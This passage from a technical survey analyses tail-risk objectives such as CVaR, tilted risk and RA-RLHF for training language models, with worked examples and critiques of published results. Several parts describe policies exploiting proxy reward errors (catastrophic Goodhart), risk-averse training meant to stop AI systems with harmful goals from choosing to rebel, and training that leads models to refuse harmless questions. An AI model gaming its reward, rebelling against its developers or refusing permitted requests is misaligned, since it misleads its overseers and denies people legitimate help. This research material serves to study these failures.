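Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, object that these results concern the exact minimiser, while the batch algorithm has no proven error bound. They also call CVaR the opposite of robust estimation, because it keeps the largest losses, which a robust estimator would discount. Their alternative has a proven error bound proportional to √ε for linear models with suitable convex losses, even when an adversary chooses the corrupted examples. But it prepares the model for a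 different kind of shift, in which the inputs move by a limited average distance. For the losses they study, this amounts to minimising the mean loss plus a penalty on the size of the parameters, with a robust estimate of the mean at each step. It gives no extra weight to a rare group, so it can't replace CVaR for protecting one.

### Negative and two-level tilts

With a negative t, the tilted risk discounts high losses smoothly instead of cutting them off. Li and colleagues tested t = −2 on a regression task, where they replaced some measurements of drug activity with random numbers, and on an image task, where they gave some CIFAR-10 photographs random labels. Each cell of the table gives results with 20%, 40% and 80% of the training data corrupted.

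| Training | Regression error | Image accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.87 / 2.83 / 4.74 | 77.5 / 71.9 / 28.4 |
| Best of the other robust methods | 1.10 / 1.51 / 4.07 | 80.5 / 75.0 / 43.3 |
| Tilted risk, t = −2 | 1.08 / 1.10 / 1.68 | 79.5 / 76.8 / 45.5 |
| Mean, on the clean examples only | 1.02 / 1.07 / 1.04 | 82.8 / 82.0 / 79.2 |

At 40% corruption, training with the tilt nearly matched training on clean data in the regression task. Random errors are a favourable case, though, because only the correct data then show a consistent pattern. When Li and colleagues made structured errors 80% of a small synthetic dataset, the tilted model could fit the errors instead. Annotators who all misread the same instruction would produce such structured errors.

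Aminian and colleagues analyse how strong a negative tilt should be. Their bound contains a penalty for contamination that shrinks as the tilt gets stronger, while other terms grow, so an intermediate tilt is best. They used this bound to choose t for logistic regression on 1,000 examples. With normally distributed outliers equal to 35% of the training data, the average loss on clean data was 0.30 for ordinary training, 0.20 with their choice of t and 0.16 with the best t from a search. Their rule requires knowing the distance between the clean and contaminated distributions, which is usually unknown for the same reason that ε is.

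The sign of t matters more than its size. Yıldırım, Demir and Doğan (2025) showed this in *Benefits of Online Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, using synthetic data that arrived one example at a time. The usual tilted weights have no effect in that setting, so the researchers dropped the logarithm from the objective and multiplied each gradient by $e^{t\ell}$. In their regression task, 90% of the points lay around one line and 10% around a parallel line four units higher. Training with t = −0.5 recovered the majority's line, while t = 0.5 gave a line between the two. In a classification task where the rare 10% were the cases to detect, training with t = 0.2 found nearly all of them but raised more false alarms. Training with t = −0.2 raised fewer false alarms but missed about half of the rare cases. The researchers knew which points mattered because they had generated the data, and they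 left the automatic choice of t to future work.

A developer who has information beyond the loss, such as each example's class, can use positive and negative tilts together. Li and colleagues do this by modifying the group objective from their fairness tests. They keep the tilt t across classes but replace each class's average loss with a tilted risk that has its own tilt, τ. With τ = −2 and t = 50, the objective gives less weight to high-loss examples within each class and more weight to a class that does badly as a whole. They tested this on the HIV-1 data with one rare example for every 20 common ones, after reshuffling 30% of the labels. Reshuffling harms the rare class most, because about 29% of the rare labels are then wrong, compared with about 1.4% of the common labels. Accuracy on the rare class was as follows.

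| Training | Clean labels | 30% reshuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 50.3% | 24.0% |
| An earlier DRO objective | 62.2% | 5.1% |
| Focal loss | 80.6% | 56.5% |
| Two-level tilt | 83.6% | 77.8% |

Training with the DRO objective worked better than training on the mean loss when the labels were clean, but far worse when they were noisy. The two-level tilt kept most of its accuracy because the class labels, though noisy, still indicated where rare valid cases were likely to be.

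Knowing who supplied each label can help even more. Li and colleagues simulated 100 annotators for CIFAR-10, of whom 20 were always right and 80 answered at random. Training with a negative tilt across annotators reached 82.5% accuracy, the same as training without the random annotators. An annotator with high losses on everything is easy to spot, whereas a single wrong label can look like a hard case.

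### Errors in a learned reward

In RLHF, the reward model's scoring errors take the place of wrong labels. Suppose a policy produces 10,000 responses, of which 200 are harmful. At α = 0.1, the tail is the 1,000 responses with the lowest scores. If 180 of those are harmful, the tail contains 90% of the harmful responses, but 82% of the responses in it are harmless. Training would make the policy avoid both kinds, perhaps by refusing questions that merely sound dangerous.

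The other 20 harmful responses scored too well to enter the tail. Ordinary RLHF would reinforce any of them that scored above average. CVaR training neither rewards nor penalises them directly, though they can gain some of the probability that the tail responses lose.

Selecting the responses with the lowest scores also selects for scoring errors that made responses look worse than they are. Suppose each score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, both following a standard normal distribution. The worst tenth of responses by score then has an average score of −2.48 but an average true quality of −1.24, with error accounting for the other half of the shortfall.

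Rare large errors are worse still, especially for small tails. Suppose the reward model is exact except that it subtracts 10 from one random response in a hundred. These errors make up a tenth of the tail at α = 0.1 and nearly all of it at α = 0.01, where the tail's average true quality is about the same as the whole population's. A developer who shrinks α to focus on the most serious harm therefore relies more heavily on the reward model's most extreme scores.

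### Heavy-tailed errors at the high end

Most theory on extreme reward errors concerns scores that are too high. Kwa and co-authors showed in 2024 that a KL limit may fail to control these errors. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* builds on their result and states that a policy can reach an arbitrarily large average proxy reward within any positive KL budget if the reference policy's rewards have a heavy upper tail. This is called catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it.

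A short construction shows how it happens. Let X be the proxy reward of a response from the reference policy, with

$$\Pr(X\ge u)=e^{-\sqrt u},$$

which gives a mean of 2. A new policy copies the reference most of the time, but with probability δ it draws only from responses that score at least u. Its KL divergence from the reference is at most

$$\delta\log\frac{1}{\Pr(X\ge u)}=\delta\sqrt u .$$

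At u = 10,000 and δ = 0.001, the divergence is at most 0.1, but the average reward rises by about 10. At u = 1,000,000 and δ = 0.0001, the divergence is still at most 0.1, and the average reward rises by about 100. If the tail were exponential, the same construction would raise the average reward by only 0.1, however large u was. None of this gain is real if the extreme scores are errors.

The 2026 paper replaces the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which more heavily penalizes responses that the policy has made far more likely. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is the log of the average squared probability ratio under the reference policy. For the policy with u = 10,000, it is about 86. The paper proves that limiting a Rényi divergence of any order above 1 keeps the average reward finite for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards that includes this example.

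In the paper's experiments, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was trained on scores from a small proxy reward model, and a stronger reward model supplied the "gold" scores. To create heavy tails, the researchers raised the size of each proxy score to a power of 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign. A power of 8 turns a score of 3 into 6,561 but leaves the order of the responses unchanged. With a KL penalty, the gold score rose and then collapsed as the proxy score kept climbing. With Rényi penalties, it usually rose and levelled off. The researchers say common open reward models look roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts, so this is a stress test and not evidence that ordinary RLHF fails this way. They also used the same penalty coefficient throughout, and a higher-order Rényi divergence is never smaller than the KL divergence for the same policy, so some of the stability with Rényi penalties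 may come from a stronger penalty.

These results concern the upper tail of the reward, while risk-averse training acts on the lower tail. A few absurdly high scores barely change CVaR. In the example with u = 10,000, they raise the mean reward by about 10 but the CVaR at α = 0.1 by less than 0.0001. CVaR no longer protects against overrated responses if the policy learns to produce them most of the time, because the whole distribution of scores then moves up, including its worst tenth. CVaR also doesn't protect against scores that are far too low, which are the errors most likely to dominate its gradient.

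### Pessimism over several reward models

One defence against overrated responses is to train several reward models and use the lower scores. Coste and co-authors studied such ensembles in 2024. Using the lower scores is also a tail objective, but the tail is over possible scores for one response, whereas in response CVaR it is over different responses to one prompt. With five equally weighted models, the average of the two lowest scores is the CVaR at α = 0.4 over the ensemble.

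| Response | Scores from five models | Mean | Two lowest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary good answer | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Answer that exploits four of the models | 4, 4, 4, 4, −3 | 2.6 | 0.5 | −3 |
| Answer that exploits all five | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Pessimism corrects the ranking of the second answer but not the third. It helps less when the models make the same mistakes. If each of the five models has a 10% chance of overrating a given harmful answer, the chance that all five overrate it is 1 in 100,000 when their errors are independent and 10% when their errors always coincide. Reward models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share many errors, including any that come from the annotators.

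Pessimism also puts more good answers in the response tail when it is combined with CVaR over responses. Suppose each of five models independently gives a good answer a very low score 2% of the time. The lowest of the five scores is then very low 9.6% of the time. An ensemble can therefore reduce the number of harmful answers left out of the tail while increasing the number of harmless ones in it. Milder rules, such as averaging the two lowest scores, reduce this side effect but give less protection.

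### Checking the cases in the tail

Supporters of tail objectives can reply that these are faults in the scores, and that a tail objective makes them easier to find. In the example with 50 wrong labels among 1,000, checking the worst 100 examples finds all 50, whereas checking 100 random examples would find about five. A reviewer can then correct the wrong labels and keep the hard cases. Neither DORO nor a negative tilt can do this from the loss alone.

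A larger α also helps. With 5% wrong labels, errors can fill half the tail at α = 0.1 but only a fifth of it at α = 0.25. This may partly explain why DORO worked best on CelebA at α = 0.25, even though the smallest group made up only about 0.8% of the data.

The worst cases are harder to review in RLHF because the policy keeps generating new responses. If each of 1,500 training steps used 512 responses, the worst tenth would be about 77,000 responses. Developers could review a sample, particularly responses on which the reward models disagree, and use the results to retrain those models.

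Reviewing the tail can't reveal harmful responses with high scores. In the earlier example, 20 harmful responses were among the 9,000 outside the tail. A random check of 300 responses from outside the tail would have about an even chance of finding at least one of the 20, so finding them requires a larger sample or a search for responses that the reward model scores too high.

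## Risk-averse reinforcement learning from human feedback

RA-RLHF applies CVaR to a language model by training it mostly on its lowest-scoring completions. Chaudhary and colleagues presented the algorithm at NeurIPS in 2024. The scores come from a fixed classifier, so the scoring errors described in the previous section can affect both the training and the reported results.

### How RA-RLHF trains a model

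Although the name refers to human feedback, nobody collected human comparisons for the published experiments. Existing classifiers of sentiment and toxicity supplied the rewards. Training has five steps:

1. Fine-tune the language model on positive or non-toxic text. The result is both the starting policy and the reference for the KL penalty.
2. Draw B prompts from the dataset and generate one completion for each with the current policy. B was 128 in the GPT-2 experiments.
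3. Score every completion with the classifier.
4. Keep the $B_0$ completions with the lowest returns and discard the rest.
5. Update the policy on the completions that remain, then go back to step 2.

The supervised start and a gradual reduction of $B_0$ are there to prevent blindness to success, the tendency of CVaR training to ignore good episodes. For the first $i_0$ iterations, $B_0$ equals B. At a later iteration m of M,

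$$B_0=\Big\lceil B\,\max\Big(\alpha,\;1-(1-\alpha)\,\frac{m-i_0}{\lceil\rho M\rceil-i_0}\Big)\Big\rceil .$$

In the film-review experiment, Chaudhary and colleagues used α = 0.4, M = 194, $i_0$ = 30 and ρ = 0.95. The algorithm therefore used all 128 completions in each of the first 30 iterations, 90 by iteration 107, and the intended fraction, 52, only in the last ten iterations. Overall, about 73% of completions contributed to an update. In one of the toxicity tasks, with α = 0.2 and 288 iterations, about 62% did. Most of the training in both cases therefore used a much wider tail than α suggests. Even the final tails, two fifths and one fifth of the batch, are wide for a method meant to prevent rare events.

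The update in step 5 uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm for RLHF. A second network, the critic, predicts the return from the text so far, and this prediction is the baseline for the advantages. PPO makes several passes over the same completions (four in these experiments), and its objective stops increasing once a token's probability has moved too far from its value before the update.

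### Where the update departs from the CVaR gradient

The exact CVaR gradient multiplies each tail completion's gradient by its return minus the threshold v, a difference that is never positive. RA-RLHF instead uses a critic as its baseline and trains it only on the completions it keeps, so the critic's predictions tend towards returns typical of the tail. The implementation then rescales the advantages to average zero, so some of the worst completions must have positive advantages.

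Suppose the four completions in a tail have returns of −1, −2, −3 and −6, and the threshold is −1. If the critic predicted the tail's average return of −3 for all of them, the multipliers before rescaling would be as follows:

| Return | Exact CVaR gradient | Tail average as baseline |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 2 |
| −2 | −1 | 1 |
| −3 | −2 | 0 |
| −6 | −5 | −3 |

The exact gradient never makes a tail completion more likely, whereas the other update reinforces the two least bad ones.

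Whether this is an error depends on why the completions are in the tail. If the prompt alone determines whether a completion falls there, training amounts to ordinary RLHF on hard prompts, and reinforcing the better completions is correct. But if the policy usually scores 2 on a prompt and by bad luck produces a completion that scores −1, the update can make that completion more likely when the rest of the tail is worse. The tasks are closer to the first case, because a hostile opening makes a low score likely whatever follows. The departure would matter more in a chatbot that fails occasionally on every prompt, like model B in the earlier section.

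RA-RLHF also applies the KL penalty only to the completions it keeps, and adjusts the penalty's strength based on those same completions. It uses the soft risk schedule of Greenberg and colleagues but not their sampler, so the number of hard prompts in training depends on the dataset.

### Results on film reviews and toxic text

In all three tasks, a model continues a piece of text. The main experiments used GPT-2, with 117 million parameters. In one task, it read up to 64 tokens of an IMDB film review and wrote up to 48 more, with a reward for positive sentiment. In the other two, it was rewarded for non-toxic continuations of comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages (the Jigsaw dataset) and of text from the web (RealToxicityPrompts). In both toxicity tasks, 30% of the training examples and half of the test examples were toxic.

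The table gives average scores on the tail prompts, where higher is better. The ± figures are standard deviations over three training seeds. Quark is an earlier method for unlearning unwanted behaviour, tested here with a larger version of GPT-2.

| Training | Film reviews | Jigsaw | RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (GPT-2) | −2.61 | 0.35 | 1.66 |
| Supervised only | −2.47 | 0.53 | 1.15 |
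| Quark | −2.01 | 1.52 | 2.59 |
| Ordinary RLHF | −1.16 ± 0.37 | 1.69 ± 0.03 | 2.56 ± 0.08 |
| RA-RLHF | −0.44 ± 0.51 | 2.06 ± 0.06 | 2.83 ± 0.05 |

RA-RLHF scored highest on all three tasks. The largest gain, 0.72 on film reviews, is the least certain because it is only about twice its standard error, which is too little to rule out chance with three seeds. The toxicity gains of 0.36 and 0.27 are smaller but about ten and five times their standard errors.

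The tails in the toxicity tests are broad, including every prompt with a score of +5 or lower. The scores appear to be the classifier's log-odds of toxicity with the sign reversed. If so, a score of +5 means a toxicity probability of only 0.7%, and the improvement on Jigsaw from 1.69 to 2.06 means that probability fell from about 16% to 11%.

RA-RLHF also did better than ordinary RLHF on average across all test prompts. The next table gives the two cases in which Chaudhary and colleagues report both averages, each from a single seed. GPT-J has 6 billion parameters.

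| Model and task | Measure | Ordinary RLHF | RA-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, RealToxicityPrompts | All prompts | 4.29 | 4.58 |
| | Tail prompts | 2.44 | 2.83 |
| | Perplexity | 147.3 | 155.2 |
| GPT-J, film reviews | All prompts | 1.01 | 1.24 |
| | Tail prompts | −1.51 | −1.11 |
| | Perplexity | 22.1 | 23.0 |

RA-RLHF's higher average reward makes its tail gains harder to interpret. If ordinary RLHF had reached the optimum of its KL-penalised objective, any policy with a higher average reward would have to be further from the reference policy. So either ordinary training was incomplete, or RA-RLHF moved the policy further from the reference.

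Chaudhary and colleagues suggest that RA-RLHF has higher perplexity because it makes "more aggressive adjustments". Their tests of different tail fractions are consistent with this. On film reviews, reducing the tail fraction α from 0.4 to 0.2 raised the average reward from 1.57 to 1.76 and the perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6. The training included a controller that adjusts the KL penalty to bring the divergence towards a target, but at the settings used it could change the penalty by at most 0.26% per iteration. Over the 194 iterations, it could raise the coefficient from 0.2 to at most 0.33, so it could not ensure that the two methods ended equally far from the reference model.

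Some of the tail improvement may therefore come from stronger optimisation overall. In one comparison, the tail gained 0.39 and the overall average gained 0.29. In another, the gains were 0.40 and 0.23. An ordinary RLHF run with a weaker KL penalty, matched to RA-RLHF on perplexity or KL divergence, would show how much of the difference remains.

### What the scores leave out

The same classifier supplied the rewards and graded the results, so a policy that had learned to exploit the classifier's errors would still score well. The paper checked language quality mainly with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a fixed set of human-written text (lower is better). For GPT-2 on film reviews, perplexity was 44.3 after ordinary RLHF and 47.4 after RA-RLHF, so the typical probability the model gave to each correct next token was about 6% lower after RA-RLHF. The diversity of the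 generated vocabulary barely changed.

However, perplexity on positive reviews can't detect a completion that contradicts its prompt. One test prompt called a film awful and its plot stupid, then broke off after the words "The acting". The RA-RLHF model continued that the acting was fantastic and that the reviewer would watch the film over and over again. This raised the sentiment score from −2.99 for the prompt to +0.69, compared with −1.50 for ordinary RLHF's completion. The completion scores very well on the reward, but a reader would find the review incoherent. The toxicity tasks are more relevant than the film reviews because avoiding abuse after a hostile opening is closer to what a developer would want from safety training.

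The GPT-J experiment adds little evidence about larger models. Because of a 24-hour compute limit, training covered only 70% of the data. Memory limits forced Chaudhary and colleagues to reduce the batch to eight completions, of which the worst 40% is only four, and to use a fine-tuned GPT-2 as the reference policy. The KL penalty therefore pulled the larger model towards a much smaller one. They also note that they did not test question answering, the setting in which most chatbots are used.

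### One policy with an adjustable tail fraction

RA-RLHF fixes α before training, so each value of α needs its own policy. In September 2026, Liu and colleagues proposed risk-conditioned fine-tuning, which trains one policy that takes α as an input. Their method also uses Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula instead of selecting the worst completions. The formula requires a threshold for each prompt and each α.

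A small network predicts this threshold, η, from α and the average of the prompt's token embeddings (the vectors that represent the tokens inside the model). The policy generates 32 responses to each prompt. As in the joint descent described earlier, training lowers the threshold when more than a fraction α of the responses fall at or below it, and raises it when fewer do.

Writing G for a response's reward after the KL charge, and β for the KL coefficient, the policy gradient multiplies the response's gradient by

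$$\eta-\frac{(\eta-G)_+}{\alpha}-\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\,\mathbf 1\{G\le\eta\},$$

where the last factor is 1 for responses at or below the threshold and 0 for the others. Without the β term, the four responses from earlier sections, with rewards of 2, 2, 2 and −2, have multipliers of 2, 2, 2 and −6 at α = 0.5 and η = 2. The sum now covers all responses and not just the tail, so subtracting a constant from every multiplier leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Subtracting 2 gives 0, 0, 0 and −8, and averaging over the four responses gives the bad one a multiplier of −2, exactly as in the CVaR gradient.

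The β term arises because G includes the policy's own log-probability, which changes as the policy changes. In ordinary RLHF, the effect of this change averages to zero over all responses, but not over the tail. The PPO update in RA-RLHF omits this term. With β = 0.05 and α = 0.1, the term equals −0.5 for each tail response, so leaving it out can matter when rewards are small.

The policy also has to respond to α. In Liu and colleagues' preferred version, the original weights stay fixed and the method learns five sets of small changes to the model's attention layers. A small network converts α into five proportions that add up to 1, and the model mixes the changes in those proportions. This adds about 1% to the parameter count of Pythia-70M, the smallest model tested. Writing α into the prompt instead gave weaker control, even after training.

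The researchers trained at α = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and tested at the values halfway between. Their tasks were film reviews, RealToxicityPrompts and a safety task with questions covering 19 categories of harm. On the safety task, a learned cost model rates how harmful each answer is, and the reported score is the negative of that cost. For every test prompt, they generated 64 responses and averaged the scores of the worst fraction α, such as the worst 13 for α = 0.2.

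With Pythia-70M on the safety task, the adjustable policy scored 8.54 at α = 0.2, compared with 8.58 for an RA-RLHF policy trained specifically for that value. As expected, raising the input α lowered the adjustable policy's score on the worst fifth of its responses, from 8.55 at α = 0.16 to 7.85 at 0.26 and 6.12 at 0.46.

A simpler way to reach an intermediate α is to average the logits of two separately trained policies (logits are the values that the softmax turns into probabilities). This scored only 7.20 at α = 0.2. Liu and colleagues explain why it can fail. Suppose one policy gives a safe, a balanced and an unsafe answer with probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1%, and the other gives them with probabilities of 1%, 1% and 98%. Averaging their logits gives the balanced answer a probability of only about 5%, because neither policy learned to give it.

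The theory does little to show that the adjustable policy works between its training values of α. Liu and colleagues prove that the policy's shortfall from the best possible CVaR is at most its shortfall at the training values plus 2Lh, where h is the gap between neighbouring training values. The constant L is at least the full range of possible returns divided by the smallest α. With h = 0.2 and a smallest α of 0.1, 2Lh is at least four times that range, but no shortfall can exceed the range. The bound would be informative only if the training values were less than 0.05 apart.

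It is also unclear who should set α when a policy is adjustable. Liu and colleagues note that there is no accepted procedure for choosing it, and that a user could make the model less cautious by selecting a large α. For high-stakes uses, they recommend restricting α to a range the developer has validated, logging the chosen values and keeping external safety filters.

### Whether a small tail fraction costs performance elsewhere

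Training on a narrow tail might improve the worst responses at the expense of the rest. We can test this by comparing RA-RLHF policies that Liu and colleagues trained at different values of α. The table gives scores for Pythia-70M on the worst 20% and the worst 80% of responses, where higher is better.

| Training | Safety | Film reviews | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| RA-RLHF, α = 0.1 | 8.48 / 9.14 | 0.66 / 0.79 | −0.105 / −0.086 |
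| RA-RLHF, α = 0.9 | 5.57 / 8.74 | 0.29 / 0.89 | −0.292 / −0.094 |
| Adjustable policy | 8.54 / 9.19 | 0.67 / 0.90 | −0.105 / −0.083 |

On the safety task, training at α = 0.1 instead of 0.9 raised the score on the worst fifth of responses from 5.57 to 8.48 and on the worst 80% from 8.74 to 9.14. On film reviews, the score on the worst fifth rose from 0.29 to 0.66, but the score on the worst 80% fell from 0.89 to 0.79. That fall is well within the noise, as the scores had standard deviations of about 0.25 over five seeds, so it is only weak evidence of a trade-off.

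The safety result is surprising for the same reason as RA-RLHF's higher average in the earlier experiments. A policy trained on the worst 90% of responses should do well on the worst 80%, since the two tails are nearly the same. If it does worse there than a policy trained on the worst 10%, the likely reasons are incomplete training or a larger move away from the reference. Neither would show that training on a narrow tail has no drawbacks.

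There is a more basic problem with these figures, which is that they are not consistent with one another. Take the film-review policy trained at α = 0.9. Its reported score is 0.49 on the worst 40% of responses and 0.69 on the worst 60%. The fifth of responses between those two points would then need an average score of

$$\frac{0.6\times0.69-0.4\times0.49}{0.2}=1.09 .$$

But each score is the probability that the review is positive, so it can't exceed 1. The safety scores are also inconsistent. The responses are sorted from worst to best, yet for the policy trained at α = 0.1, the scores imply an average of 9.82 for responses between the 40% and 60% points and 9.38 for those between 60% and 80%. Separate training runs for each column could explain these mismatches, since results vary so much between seeds, but a row would then not describe the trade-off within one policy.

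The results for larger models don't resolve this. For every policy trained at a fixed α, the Pythia-2.8B score equals the Pythia-70M score plus exactly 0.05 on the safety task, 0.01 on film reviews and 0.005 on toxicity. Llama-3.1-8B, tested only on safety, scores 0.11 or 0.12 higher than Pythia-70M in every case. Independent runs with a spread of about 0.2 between seeds would be unlikely to differ by such constant amounts. The three model sizes therefore should not count as separate confirmations, and the table as a whole is weak evidence for or against a trade-off.

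To reduce the dependence on the training scores, Liu and colleagues had Gemma 4, a language model with 31 billion parameters, rate the safety of responses from 0 to 10. On the safety task, the untrained Pythia-70M never beat the adjustable policy, while RA-RLHF policies trained for each target α won 52.5% to 56.4% of comparisons. So the improvement over the untrained model does not depend only on the original cost model. But Liu and colleagues did not use Gemma 4 to compare policies trained at α = 0.1 and α = 0.9, so its ratings don't show whether a narrow tail has a drawback.

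None of the three scores measures helpfulness, where a drawback would be most likely to appear. A policy could achieve a low harmfulness cost by refusing every request, including harmless ones. In the sample answers from Pythia-2.8B, the safety score did distinguish between refusals. When a user asked how to poison their boss, the adjustable policy refused at all four settings. At α = 0.8, it added that any attempt to make a lethal poison should have professional supervision, and that answer scored −2.29, compared with 4.53 for the refusal at α = 0.2.

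Both groups of researchers tested on held-out prompts from the same datasets as the training prompts, so the results are also weak evidence of how the policies would handle unfamiliar inputs. A policy that had learned to handle Wikipedia insults or a familiar style of harmful question could still fail on a jailbreak or in another language.

Liu and colleagues ran RA-RLHF from its published code, so their work is also a partial outside check on the algorithm. They didn't test the main claim, that RA-RLHF beats ordinary RLHF on the tail, because their baselines don't include ordinary RLHF. The closest baseline is the policy trained at α = 0.9. Neither paper reports a released model trained with a tail objective.

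### The objective's risk aversion and the model's own

A risk-averse training objective such as CVaR changes how much each scored response influences the model, but it need not make the model itself averse to risk. In contrast, Thornley and MacAskill proposed in 2026 that developers train AI systems to be risk-averse about resources such as money and computing power. A system with harmful goals might then prefer a high chance of a modest payment for cooperating to a small chance of gaining far more by rebelling. Such training doesn't need a tail objective, since a developer can maximise the average of a reward for choosing a sure $40 over an even chance of $100. However, developers can afford to train only on small gambles, while the dangerous choices involve enormous ones. To test whether the training carries over, researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters,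 on gambles with prizes of at most $100, then offered it hypothetical gambles for astronomical amounts. After supervised fine-tuning, it chose to cooperate about 70% of the time, up from about 2% before, and to rebel in nearly a third of cases.

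## Limits on the whole distribution of harm

RA-RLHF trains on a single score, which has to reflect everything a developer wants from an answer. An alternative is to score helpfulness and harm separately, then maximise average helpfulness subject to a limit on harm. The limit can apply to the average harm score, the tail of the harm scores or their whole distribution.

### A limit on average cost

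In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had annotators label each answer as safe or harmful after checking 14 categories of harm, then rank the answers to each prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The annotators agreed with each other on 69.0% of helpfulness judgements and 66.5% of safety judgements, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference.

The helpfulness rankings train a reward model r, and the harmlessness rankings train a cost model c. Comparisons determine only the differences in cost between answers to the same prompt, so the safety labels are needed to set the zero point. An imaginary answer with a cost of 0 marks the boundary between safe and harmful, which makes the probability that an answer is harmful $1/(1+e^{-c})$. A cost of 2 corresponds to a probability of 88%, and a cost of −2 to 12%.

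Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of at most 0. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they limited the average instead:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)]\le\tau .$$

Training replaces the limit with a penalty of λ times the cost. The multiplier λ rises while the average cost is above τ and falls while it is below τ, but never drops below 0. Suppose a harmful answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of 1, and a refusal has a reward of 0 and a cost of −1. Their penalised scores are 3 − λ and λ, so training favours the refusal once λ exceeds 1.5.

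The researchers applied the method to Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, in three rounds of annotation and training. From the second round on, they added prompts that had provoked harmful answers. On their evaluation prompts, human annotators judged 53.08% of the original model's answers harmful, but only 2.45% of the final model's. The final model also scored higher on helpfulness. Training with a fixed penalty did worse at all seven weights they tried, from 0.01 to 100. With exact optimisation, a fixed weight equal to the final λ would give the same policy, so the advantage probably comes from finding a suitable weight during training.

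A limit on average cost lets harmless answers offset harmful ones. Suppose a policy's harmless answers each have a cost of −2 and its harmful answers each have a cost of 6. If τ = 0, up to 25% of its answers can be harmful. If the harmless answers become blander and their cost falls to −5, the limit allows up to 45% to be harmful, even though the probability that an answer classed as harmless is actually harmful has only fallen from 12% to 0.7%.

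### Limits on quantiles and tails

A quantile limit requires $\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(c)\le\tau$, so at most a fraction α of responses may have a cost above τ. A CVaR limit requires $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(c)\le\tau$, so the average cost of the worst α fraction must be at most τ. The table shows the largest share of harmful answers that each limit allows when τ = 0 and α = 0.1.

| Limit | Harmless −2, harmful 6 | Harmless −5, harmful 6 | Harmless −2, harmful 60 |
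|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 25% | 45% | 3.2% |
| Quantile | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| CVaR | 2.5% | 4.5% | 0.32% |
| Every response | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At the same threshold, the CVaR limit is always at least as strict as the quantile and average limits, because CVaR is never smaller than VaR or the mean. The quantile limit can be stricter or looser than the average limit. The quantile limit doesn't depend on how harmful the worst answers are. The average limit does, but it lets mild answers offset severe ones. The CVaR limit allows this only within the worst tenth of answers.

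*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) compares limits on the average cost with limits on the CVaR, for costs that are never negative. Apart from estimation error, limiting the average to τ guarantees only that the CVaR is at most τ/α. At α = 0.1, that is ten times what a CVaR limit of τ allows. The costs in Safe RLHF can be negative, so even that weaker guarantee doesn't apply. In the first column of the table, a policy whose average cost is exactly at the limit of 0 has a CVaR of 6.

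First-order stochastic dominance compares two whole distributions. A policy's costs are stochastically smaller than a reference policy's if

$$Q_\pi(u)\le Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(u)\quad\text{for every }u\text{ between 0 and 1},$$

where Q(u) is the u-quantile of the cost. Equivalently, the new policy exceeds every possible cost threshold no more often than the reference does. Its mean, VaR, CVaR and every spectral risk measure are then no higher than the reference's, so dominance is stricter than requiring any one of these not to get worse. Suppose the reference has a cost of −2 on 90% of answers and 6 on the rest, and a new policy has a cost of −2 on 95% and 7 on the rest. The CVaR at α = 0.1 falls from 6 to 2.5, but dominance still rejects the new policy because its worst answers are slightly worse.

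However, the dominance test only compares a policy's harm with that of the reference policy. If the reference policy gives harmful answers half the time, an exact copy of it passes.

### Quantile gaps in RAD

Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), which Chittepu and colleagues proposed in March 2026, keeps the separate reward and cost models but replaces the average limit with one based on dominance. Exact dominance is hard to optimise, so RAD adds up the improvements over the reference policy and requires the total to reach a chosen amount κ:

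$$G_w=\int_0^1 w(u)\,\big(Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(u)-Q_\pi(u)\big)_+\,du\;\ge\;\kappa .$$

The weights w(u) play the same role as the risk spectrum φ in the CVaR section, so a developer can choose them to match the mean, CVaR or another spectral risk measure.

The constraint counts only quantiles where the new policy has a lower cost. Let $D_w$ be the weighted total for quantiles where its cost is higher. Then the reduction in the chosen risk measure is

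$$\rho_w(\mathrm{ref})-\rho_w(\pi)=G_w-D_w .$$

Meeting the constraint therefore guarantees a reduction only if $D_w$ is less than κ, and guarantees the full reduction of κ only if $D_w$ is zero. Chittepu and colleagues say that $D_w$ typically approaches zero near the end of training, but they don't prove that it must.

Suppose the reference policy has a cost of 0 on every answer, and a new policy has a cost of −20 on 95% of answers and 100 on the other 5%. With κ = 10, the new policy satisfies the constraint under both sets of weights:

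| Weights | $G_w$ | $D_w$ | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 19 | 5 | 14 |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | 10 | 50 | −40 |

The CVaR has risen by 40, so a true CVaR limit would reject this policy. The equal-weight version is even looser than Safe RLHF's limit. Any policy that lowers the average cost by at least κ has $G-D\ge\kappa$ and so satisfies RAD's constraint, but a policy can satisfy RAD's constraint without lowering the average cost by that much.

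The same gap affects training. When the new policy is worse than the reference at some quantile, a small change in the harm at that quantile has no effect on $G_w$. The constraint then provides no training signal to reduce that harm, apart from the effect of a slight smoothing that makes the objective differentiable.

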